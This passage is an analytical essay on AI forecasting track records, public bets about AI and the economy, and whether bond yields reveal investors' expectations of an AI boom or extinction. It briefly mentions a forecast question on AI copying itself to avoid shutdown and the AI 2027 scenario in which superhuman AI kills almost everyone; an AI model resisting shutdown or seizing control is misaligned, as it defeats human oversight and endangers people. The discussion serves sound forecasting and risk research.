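Even this well-specified question left some details unclear. The challenge they based it on required the AI to be publicly available before the contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the wager, Christiano noted confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. He eventually confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

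The medal was also less informative than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the unsolved one, problem 6, was far beyond anything AI had managed. Christiano's rule picked problem 6 as the hardest that year, so his 4% forecast did well.

### Why the two sides disagree

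The institute's follow-up in April and May 2023 brought 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics together for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* rules out the simplest explanations for their disagreement, low effort and misunderstanding. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

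The worriers and sceptics also disagreed little about the next few years. Participants searched for a question resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the two sides by only about 1.2 points. The worriers would relax somewhat if testers found no such ability, and the sceptics would take the theory more seriously if testers found one.

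The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median worrier gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median sceptic gave 90%. They differed on what would follow. The worriers expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worriers gave a 40% chance of some severe outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%.

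Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Worried forecasters began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. Both starting points are compatible with almost anything that might happen by 2030, so a few more years of scored questions probably won't show which is better.

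### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now surveys a larger group repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this group, which includes 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In early results, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Within roughly the first year, an internal OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow.

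The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes another near miss. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a model from the AI company Anthropic.

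Panelists have been raising their estimates of AI's importance, and superforecasters have raised theirs more than experts have. In mid-2025 the most common superforecaster view was that AI would be a "technology of the decade" by 2040, on a par with credit cards. By spring 2026 the most common view was that it would be a "technology of the century", like electricity. Superforecasters have also caught up with experts on how fast they expect AI to advance. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work for a comparable cost.

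The AGI question resolves according to whether most panelists agree that AGI exists, so forecasters are partly predicting their colleagues' opinions. Questions like this are easy to misreport, and the institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic pointed out an error involving another one.

The panel's newest forecasts, from May and June 2026, also cover dates well before 2100. The median expert put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, rising to 1% and 5% by 2050. For a much smaller catastrophe, causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters gave a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. Those who doubt that AI will cause extinction are therefore not generally complacent about its risks.

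### Wagers on metals, germs and jobs

Public bets on measurable outcomes also produce a record, though a short one. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation from overpopulation, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more after inflation in ten years. Ehrlich chose a notional $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the world had about 800 million more people, but all five metals were cheaper after inflation, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

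Simon's win became a standard argument against predictions of catastrophe, but it depended on the decade. Commodity prices were unusually high in 1980, when the bet began. Economists who later reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Metal prices were also a poor measure of Ehrlich's main fear, famine, and his famine forecast failed much more clearly than his bet did.

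The astronomer Martin Rees predicted in 2002 that by the end of 2020, bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, so the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or spread from animals, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about. A bet on deaths "caused by AI" could be hard to settle for the same reason if, for example, people died after a hacker used an AI system to shut down a hospital network.

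Bets on economic statistics are easier to settle. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*, a public wager on US unemployment, the bettors rely on the Federal Reserve's published figures and discuss what to do if the government stops collecting them.

Freddie deBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026) proposes a bet meant to cover the whole dispute. DeBoer, a writer, thinks predictions about AI are wildly exaggerated, while Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worries about AI catastrophe. In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the US economy would still be basically normal on 14 February 2029. He would win only if all 17 of his conditions held, including unemployment of 18% or less, inflation-adjusted output between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category losing half its jobs.

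Most of the limits are generous to deBoer, Alexander's opponent. Output would have to grow by about 10.5% a year for three years to exceed its upper limit, and economists expect around 4% even with rapid AI progress. American unemployment stayed under 15% even in the pandemic. But deBoer loses if any one condition fails, and some could fail for ordinary reasons. A commenter in *zeshen's Shortform* sided with him on everything except the occupational categories, because some are small enough to halve without an upheaval. Traders in *Would Freddie deBoer win* gave him only about a 60% chance of winning on all 17 conditions.

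Alexander didn't take the bet on those terms. His refusal is weak evidence about his beliefs, because someone can expect an AI catastrophe in the 2030s and still expect fairly normal statistics in early 2029. If deBoer's conditions hold, that will be strong evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment by then, but very little evidence against the expert median of 3% for extinction by 2100.

DeBoer's essay also covers a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. DeBoer rightly counted it as a miss. During 2026, however, AI came to write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's main mistake was the date. A forecaster who is regularly a year or two early is unreliable in a different way from one who predicts things that never happen.

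### Pinker, Alexander and AI 2027

Sceptics make predictions about AI too, and many now look wrong. In October 2026 Alexander published an open letter to Pinker reviewing his earlier remarks. In 2019, around the time of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, Pinker doubted that such systems would become much more intelligent. In 2022 he doubted that larger versions would stop failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 managed that the following year. In 2023 he pointed out that the models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

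Alexander had argued in 2022 that scaling up the models would fix such failures, and he was right. But he chose the quotations himself, and he was writing as an opponent. Pinker gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his forecasts, and a word like "exponentially" is open to interpretation. His errors are about what AI can do, and his separate argument, that intelligence is a set of particular skills rather than a quantity of power, might still be a reason to doubt that smarter AI would take over. He has lost some credibility, though, because he used much the same argument to predict that progress would stall.

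Predictions that the AI business would collapse deserve the same treatment. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, against $25,000 from Marcus. A crash required at least two of three events, including annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI and a quarter in which Nvidia's sales to data centres fell below $8.5 billion. With less than a month left, revenues are far above those levels. The bet was worth taking if Remmelt thought a crash more than about 17% likely, so losing would be no great embarrassment.

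Alexander himself co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI progress accelerates until superhuman systems appear in late 2027. In one of its two endings, they kill almost everyone. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

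If that pace continued, an event the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months, in the spring of 2029. DeBoer's deadline falls slightly before that, so Alexander could have taken the bet and lost even if he had been broadly right on the slower schedule.

The scenario's own team did the grading and had reasons to be generous, although its finding of 65% is not favorable. A scenario is also harder to score than a probability. *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events in detail, and some of its writers expected superhuman AI later than the scenario depicts. The 2025 predictions test how fast the early steps would come. They have little bearing on whether superhuman AI would want to kill anyone, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about extinction.

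### Whether skill carries over to unprecedented events

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their AI as Normal Technology essay on extinction estimates that governments should not base policy on these numbers. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents. AI extinction has no such set of cases, and borrowing one can produce almost any answer, depending on whether the cases are species that humans wiped out or technologies that people once feared. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and old craters, but there is no comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves expert judgment, which they regard as a guess with a number attached. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risks.

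The tournament gives them considerable support. Better short-range forecasters disagreed about extinction, and the wording of a question can affect the answers more than its content does. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. An institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be much less susceptible to wording, which is plausible, but nobody had tested it at the time. Even a thousandth of the effect seen in the public would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

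One reply is that the same argument would rule out forecasts of wars, elections and financial crises, which also lack a tidy set of past cases, yet superforecasters built their reputation by doing well on such questions. Their record shows that judgment can work without good statistics, at least over the year or two that most of those questions covered, but it is weaker evidence about a forecast for 2100. In 2022 Karger and colleagues, who favour such methods, acknowledged that the gains might be modest and extend only one to five years ahead, though they thought this would still save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

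Another reply is that a government has to act on some estimate, whether or not it writes one down. A government that ignores AI risk acts as if the risk were very small, and it has no better evidence for that estimate than Yudkowsky has for his. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies equally to confident dismissals, so it can't justify treating the sceptics' 0.12% as the safe default.

The exact figure may also matter less than the argument over it suggests. Some sceptics in the follow-up study thought even a 1% risk was high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. People who think this way can support precautions without settling who is the better forecaster, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% will probably never agree on precautions that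 require large sacrifices, such as halting AI development.

Narayanan co-wrote the expert panel's first paper, so he does not object to forecasting as such. An AI system could answer the hundred thousand or so questions needed to detect that a forecaster exaggerates small risks, which no person will ever do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now probably match the best humans on its running test. Good Judgment, the company that organises professional superforecasters, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. An AI forecaster could therefore earn a good record on small probabilities sooner than any human, but its estimate for 2100 would still rest on the assumption that skill over weeks carries over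 to decades.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. It will be the first chance to see whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight.

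## Interest rates as a measure of what investors expect

Investors reprice long-term bonds every trading day, while a forecaster's record takes years to build. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would rise far above their usual level if investors expected either a boom or extinction. They later turned the post into a paper with the same central claim. They last revised it in June 2026.

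### Why a boom and an extinction should both raise rates

A household that earns $50,000 this year and expects to earn $500,000 next year values an extra dollar much more now than it will then, so it has good reason to spend its savings and borrow. Economists call this preference for steady spending consumption smoothing. If most households expect the same rise in income, there are many borrowers and few lenders, and the interest rate rises until enough people agree to postpone some spending. People who expect to die next year also have no reason to save, unless they want to leave money to someone. If they expect everyone to die, they don't have that reason either.

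The argument applies to real rates on long loans, because a loan that ends before AI changes anything should carry an ordinary rate. Over a year or two, central banks also strongly influence rates, and raising them slows the economy, so high rates can go with low growth. Over a decade or more, wages and prices have time to adjust, and Chow and colleagues expect higher growth to go with higher real rates.

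### The formula

In its simplest form, the relationship is

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

Here r is the real interest rate per year on a loan of a given length, and ρ is impatience, the yearly premium people want for waiting, all else equal. The hazard rate of extinction is δ, and g is the average yearly growth of consumption over the life of the loan. How quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer is γ, and v is the variance of growth, which measures its uncertainty. The last term represents precautionary saving. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor save more in case they are poor, so they accept a lower rate. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ, but it is easier to follow as a separate term.

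With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and no uncertainty, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% would give 31%. Economists disagree about γ. The usual estimates run from about 0.5 to 5, which would put the real rate at 30% growth between 16% and 151%. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues collected for the 2023 post never went above 5%, so any rate in that range would be unmistakable.

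That example assumes that everyone is certain of the boom. Suppose instead that investors see a 10% chance of ten years of 30% growth and a 90% chance of ordinary 2% growth. The interest rate is then about 4%, not the 5.8% implied by average expected growth of 4.8%. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume about fourteen times as much, so a dollar repaid to them then is worth very little. Its value can't fall much further, so a bigger boom would hardly raise the rate. A 10% chance of a boom therefore adds about one percentage point, nearly the same as a 10% chance of extinction.

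The risk of a bad outcome can easily cancel this rise. Suppose investors still see a 10% chance of a boom, but also a 10% chance that consumption halves, and expect ordinary growth otherwise. A dollar is worth twice as much to someone whose spending has halved, so people save for that possibility, and the rate falls to about 2.5%, below the 3% they would accept if they had never heard of AI. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their 2023 model, a 20% chance of lasting stagnation by 2053 offset most of the rise produced by an 80% chance that AI would arrive on the schedule forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

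### How much extinction risk adds

Extinction risk is easier to convert into an interest rate. Suppose lenders come to believe that there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. Only 90% of possible futures then contain anyone to repay the loan or enjoy the money, so lenders want repayments about 11% larger (1 divided by 0.9). Spread over ten years, that is an extra 1.05% a year. In general, if p is the chance of extinction over T years, the hazard rate is

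δ = −ln(1 − p) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The whole hazard rate goes into the real interest rate, whatever the value of γ.

| What all investors believe about extinction | Percentage points added to the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 3% by 2100 | 0.04 |
| 1% within ten years | 0.10 |
| 20% by 2100 | 0.30 |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.93 |

The two rows for 2100 use the median AI expert's forecast in the 2022 tournament and the concerned side's forecast in the adversarial collaboration, with the risk spread evenly from 2026. The concerned side's 20% covered all existential catastrophes, so extinction alone would add less than 0.30 points.

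These additions are small next to the market's ordinary movements. According to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate (I:10YRTR)*, which uses US Treasury data, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.32% to 2.36% on 13 July 2026, a one-day change as large as the effect of a 3% risk by 2100. Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* gives a low of 1.72% on 27 February and a high of 2.21% on 8 June. That rise of about half a point is larger than the effect of a 20% risk by 2100.

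Bond investors as a group clearly don't believe that extinction within five years is as likely as not. On 13 April 2026, five-year TIPS paid 1.26% a year above inflation, according to Trading Economics' *United States 30 Year TIPS Yield*. If investors had believed that, it would have added 13.9 points to the rate, which means the real rate without the risk of extinction would have been about −12.6% a year. Even in March 2022, when rates were exceptionally low, the ten-year real yield was only around −1%.

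The yields don't rule out a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. That risk would account for 1.05 points of July's 2.36% yield, and the remaining 1.3% is unremarkable next to the long-run average of 0.99% that YCharts gives. People who fear extinction usually also fear lesser disasters that would leave survivors poorer, and this second fear would hide the first by lowering yields. The 10% chance of halved consumption in the earlier example offsets a 10% chance of extinction as easily as it offsets a boom.

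People have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from interest rates than the rates support. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues from interest rates and asset prices that investors give transformative AGI by 2043 a low probability. Rates at the time were reasonable evidence against a high probability. But a 1% chance of extinction over twenty years adds 0.05 percentage points to the rate and a 5% chance adds 0.26, and that difference is too small to identify from a bond yield.

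### Evidence that growth and real rates move together

Most government bonds pay fixed sums, so to calculate a real interest rate, economists usually have to estimate the inflation that lenders expected. Many base the estimate on past inflation, which can be a poor guide to expectations. In September 2023, US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected them to rise 2.7% over the next year.

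To measure interest rates net of expected inflation, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries in the November 2023 version of their paper. For a larger set of countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation predictions from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. They then subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk, because lenders charge unreliable governments more whatever growth they expect. The inflation predictions came from a survey covering 89 countries over about 30 years, which also supplied growth forecasts.

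An extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate about 0.6 points higher in the inflation-linked sample (around 400 observations), but only 0.19 points higher in the larger sample (about 1,700 to 2,000 observations). Chow and colleagues trust changes over time more, because a country's default risk and other peculiarities distort the level of its rates. They compared changes in expected growth with changes in real rates between consecutive surveys, over two years and over five years. All twelve estimates are positive, and they average 0.53.

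That is decent evidence that expected growth and interest rates move in the same direction, but expected growth explains at most 10% of the variation in rate changes in any of those twelve comparisons. The changes in expected growth were also small. To avoid outliers, the paper excludes cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although it reports that the signs stay the same with those cases included. Nobody has observed how rates respond when investors come to expect growth of 30%.

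Still, if the average estimate held for a jump in growth from 2% to 30%, real interest rates would rise by about 15 percentage points, which would be obvious. For a rise in growth from 2.5% to 4%, roughly the difference between the median forecast for the US economy and what experts expect if AI progress is rapid, the same estimate implies an increase of 0.8 points, which could easily have another cause.

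Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version of the paper as finding that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the difference to those studies' use of shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The paper's December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, makes the stronger claim that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates. Causation is harder to establish, because something else, such as an investment boom, could raise both growth expectations and rates.

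The 2023 post also compared real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to precede faster growth, but the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are far fewer independent cases than points on the graph, a limitation noted in the post. If the fitted line is taken "far too seriously", in the post's words, the US real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied average growth of 2.6% over the following decade. On the same line, the July 2026 yield implies growth of about 3.4%.

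All of this evidence is about growth. Chow and colleagues looked for studies of how interest rates respond to extinction risk and found essentially none, partly because nobody knows how that risk has changed over time.

### Real yields from 2022 to 2026

When the argument first appeared, long-term rates were low almost everywhere. The US 30-year real yield fell below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. Investors who expected an economic boom or human extinction within those 50 years would have had little reason to buy it.

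Rates have since risen considerably. On 14 September 2026 the US ten-year yield reached 4.977% and the 30-year yield 5.367%. These are nominal yields, which include compensation for expected inflation, so they can't be used directly in the formula. Real yields were much lower, at 2.36% for the ten-year in mid-July and 2.73% for the 30-year in mid-May, according to Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*.

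April's gap between nominal and TIPS yields gives a rough estimate of real yields in September. On 13 April the ten-year nominal yield was 4.31% and the ten-year TIPS yield was 1.92%, a gap of about 2.4 points. The 30-year gap was about 2.2 points. If the gaps were the same in September, real yields were about 2.6% at ten years and 3.1% at 30 years. If investors had become more worried about inflation by then, the gaps were wider and real yields lower.

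In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%. He called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. Thirty-year TIPS have yielded as much as 4.40% since 1999. He described the interest-rate test as "a simple gut check" that rules out growth of around 30% a year arriving soon. He said growth of 5% would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates.

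The yield on TIPS could understate the return investors expect if they think AI will make goods so cheap that the price level falls. TIPS payments shrink when consumer prices fall, but at maturity the US Treasury repays at least the original sum, so investors who expect falling prices would accept a lower yield to get that guarantee. However, the gap of about 2.4 points between nominal and real yields in April suggests that investors expected ordinary inflation over the following ten years, although a few may have expected something quite different.

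### Why yields have risen

From the end of 2022 to July 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 0.8 percentage points. If fear of extinction were the only cause, investors would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction within ten years by about seven percentage points. The 30-year real yield rose by 1.1 points, which on the same assumption would correspond to a risk of nearly 30% over 30 years. Both figures are far above the median expert's estimate of 3% by 2100, but there are many other, more ordinary explanations for the rise in yields.

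Inflation also affects interest rates, nominal yields most directly. In June 2026, a comment in the trade magazine LNG Industry carried a forecast that US inflation would peak at around 4%, with trade through the Strait of Hormuz still constrained after fighting in the Middle East. The forecasters linked rising long-term rates to inflation and to higher term premiums, the extra return that investors want for the risk that bond prices will fall before the bonds mature. TIPS protect against inflation but not against that risk, so their yields include a term premium too. Central banks also temporarily raise real rates to fight inflation. Halperin thinks this probably explains the rise of about 3.5 percentage points in long-term rates since their pandemic low.

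Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, try to separate these temporary influences from a lasting change. They use four models to estimate r\*, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. The models remove the term premium from TIPS yields, leaving the average short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. Many estimates of r\* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020.

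To find out why r* rose, the researchers added up its changes during three-day windows around particular kinds of news. The windows around news about taxes, government spending and deficits account for about 20% of the rise, a figure they think is probably too high because they counted such events generously. The windows around meetings of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, account for none of it. Estimates of r* fell around the release of new AI models. The researchers call the rise a puzzle.

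Their method could miss a cause that works slowly or through announcements other than model releases. Technology companies report their spending on data centres in quarterly results and fund some of it by selling bonds, and neither has to happen near the release of a new model. Halperin mentions a bond sale by Meta of about $27 billion and thinks that borrowing by AI companies is probably already pushing up rates. The insurer and investment manager MetLife also sees upward pressure on real rates from the investment boom, which comes on top of large government deficits. This ties higher rates to AI, but through companies that expect profits and, since they borrow for 30 years to build data centres, don't appear to expect extinction.

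American central bankers disagree about whether AI should raise rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who raised his estimate of r* modestly because he expects AI to increase productivity and the demand for capital. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold prices down, so the Fed can keep interest rates lower without overheating the economy. Investors who expect Warsh's view to prevail might accept lower yields for some years even if they think AI will be enormously important.

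The pattern across maturities is also hard to explain by fear of imminent disaster. From the end of 2022 to 13 April 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 0.3 points and the 30-year yield by about 1.1. A 10% risk of extinction confined to the next ten years would add 1.05 points to the ten-year rate but only 0.35 to the 30-year rate, because the longer loan spreads the same risk over three times as many years. This isn't conclusive, since expected changes in Fed policy can move the two yields by different amounts. But deficits and higher premiums for holding long bonds seem a much better explanation than growing fear of disaster in the next decade.

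Expected growth can also lower the yield on government bonds by making the government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that when the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax and spends only a little more, so holders of Treasury bonds are betting on productivity. Investors who worry about US debt might accept a lower yield if they thought AI would solve the problem, which would partly offset the increase predicted by Chow and colleagues.

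### New goods and unequal gains

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". An economy can grow by producing more of the same goods or by producing new ones, and the kind of growth affects how much people want to save. If AI only made existing goods more plentiful, someone ten times richer would have little use for another dollar. But if it produced a treatment that added 30 healthy years to a person's life, people would save now to have as much money as possible when it went on sale, and interest rates might not rise at all.

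Chow and colleagues accept this, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep extra money valuable however rich people become. Much the same happens if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', because people who all get richer together don't feel richer and so have no reason to save less. They reply that people probably don't care only about relative consumption, so rapid growth would still raise rates to some degree. With new goods, the effect on rates depends on what AI invents, which is not yet known.

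Unequal gains raise a similar difficulty, because if investors expect AI to enrich a small elite, everyone else still has reason to save, perhaps more than before. In 2023 Chow and colleagues replied that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, so the elite's wish to spend early would outweigh everyone else's wish to save. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

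The reply about wealth works only if the people who gain most from AI also set the price of safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi describe models in which they don't. Workers with few shares may buy government bonds because they fear that AI will reduce their pay, and their demand pushes yields down. Wealthy households also tend to save a larger part of any gain, so a boom in AI shares can increase the supply of savings even if nobody becomes poorer.

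None of these objections applies well to extinction. People killed by AI couldn't use new treatments, and being richer than others wouldn't protect them. Chow and colleagues note that extinction risk would still raise rates in the cases where new goods or concern with relative consumption cancel the effect of growth. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon than that they don't expect a boom.

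### The race to own capital before AI arrives

People who expect AI to replace their labour might want to own as much as possible before it does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) builds this motive into a standard growth model. In the model, when AI arrives, the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of those systems depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to build up wealth in advance.

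In this model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, even though more saving usually lowers rates. This seems to be because productive capital gives its owners a share of future AI income as well as rent. Households accept a low rent in exchange for that share, but they lend money only if the interest compensates them for giving the share up. On these assumptions, the low rates of recent years are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect AI to take over most labour soon.

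In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, growth speeds up while safe returns fall. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. The extra return that investors earn on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca has therefore built one reasonable model in which expecting AI multiplies interest rates and another in which it lowers them. The result depends more on how AI's gains are shared out, which is among the least predictable things about AI, than on how fast the economy grows.

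### Whether people who expect to die would spend more

Another objection is that people may not follow this logic, even if it is sound. Few people, on this view, respond to a forecast of doom by borrowing money for a lavish holiday. Some critics add that doing so would be a mistake. They argue that people facing extinction should plan for the future in which they survive, just as a card player in a losing position should assume that the one card that can save the game is about to turn up, because the player's choices matter only if it does.

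The card-game analogy fails because a player gets nothing from playing well in a lost game, whereas someone who spends money this year enjoys it whether or not the world survives. The formula already assumes that people plan for survival but give that future less weight as it becomes less likely. Someone who comes to see an even chance of extinction therefore saves less than before but doesn't stop saving.

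There is also evidence that people respond to the risk of their own death. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and people living near where it was offered saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. In a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

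These studies support the mechanism, but the people in them had strong, personal evidence about their own lifespan. A bond investor who has read an alarming essay about AI does not have that kind of evidence. Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, but evidence on whether it affected saving is limited. Pension funds, insurers and central banks also own much of the bond market, and they hold bonds to meet legal and financial obligations. For example, a pension manager who privately expects extinction in 2035 still has to buy bonds to cover pensions due in 2045.

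This doesn't necessarily invalidate the test. Chow and colleagues point out that even if ordinary people ignore the future completely, forward-looking traders can still move bond prices to reflect their expectations. A fund that expects rates to jump can short long-term bonds without its owners changing how much they spend.

### Whether believers can move prices

The test therefore depends on how much money believers in transformative AI control and how freely they can bet it. Suppose investors who own 2% of the relevant wealth think there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and the rest see no danger. If every investor shared the believers' view, the ten-year rate would rise by 6.93 points. If prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors' views, it rises by only 2% of that, or 0.14 points, which is too little to notice. The absence of a noticeable rise shows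 that believers are a small part of the market, which most people already knew, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

Believers could have more influence than their share of wealth suggests if they borrowed heavily to bet on higher rates. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, if the market was wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion in US Treasury bonds alone. They took this as a reason to trust the market, since investors rarely pass up that much profit.

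The bet they described has paid well, since a short position in long-term inflation-linked bonds taken in January 2023 would have made a good profit. The 30-year yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.7% in spring 2026, and a rise of that size cuts the value of a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity by about 28%. But the profit doesn't show that a belief in AI doom or an AI boom was right, because someone who took the same position only because of deficits or inflation would have made the same profit.

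Someone who expects AI to cause extinction gains from betting on higher interest rates only if other investors become alarmed in time. Someone who expects AI to cause an economic boom may receive the full payout, but it would come when they are already rich and need the money least. Both have less reason to bet than a trader who has spotted an ordinary pricing mistake, so a mistake in interest rates can last longer.

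It is also unclear how much interest rates reflect any judgment about extinction. Markets value companies well partly because investors give more money to people with a good record of judging companies, so skilled traders gradually gain influence over prices. Nobody has earned a fortune by being right about extinction, so this process can't have given the best judges of that question more influence. Traders may ignore AI forecasts because they see no way to profit from them. That would explain why interest rates stay where they are, but it would also mean that those rates reflect little judgment about extinction.

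Many of the strongest believers in a boom invest outside the bond market. Halperin says that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, to the idea that something like another industrial revolution is coming soon. Most of that money goes into AI companies and data centres, where investors can hope for a far larger return than from betting against government bonds. Halperin still thinks financial markets are good at predicting the future, and he doubts that such rapid growth will arrive in the next five or ten years. Anyone confident that it will has to explain why so few bond investors agree.

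## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Interest rates depend on inflation, deficits and central bank policy as well as investors' views about AI, and nobody can reliably separate these influences. An event study avoids much of this problem by comparing prices shortly before and after news. Suppose the ten-year yield is 4.30% two weeks before a company releases a new AI model and 4.20% two weeks after. Slow changes, such as an ageing population, have little effect on yields in four weeks, so something more recent probably caused the fall.

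If bond yields move around a single AI model release, the cause could easily be a weak jobs report or a central banker's speech. Averaging over 30 releases should cancel out most of the effect of unrelated news, which should push yields up around some dates and down around others. The remaining change reflects news about AI, provided that no other kind of news regularly arrives at the same time.

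Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fall when new AI models are released. Under Chow and colleagues' formula, yields should rise if a release makes investors expect a boom or fear extinction.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of their study covers major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies appear most often near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from competing models. The models run from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. There are 30 release dates, one fewer than the number of models, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

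Andrews and Farboodi follow bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They start early because news of a model can leak. For example, METR, which tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

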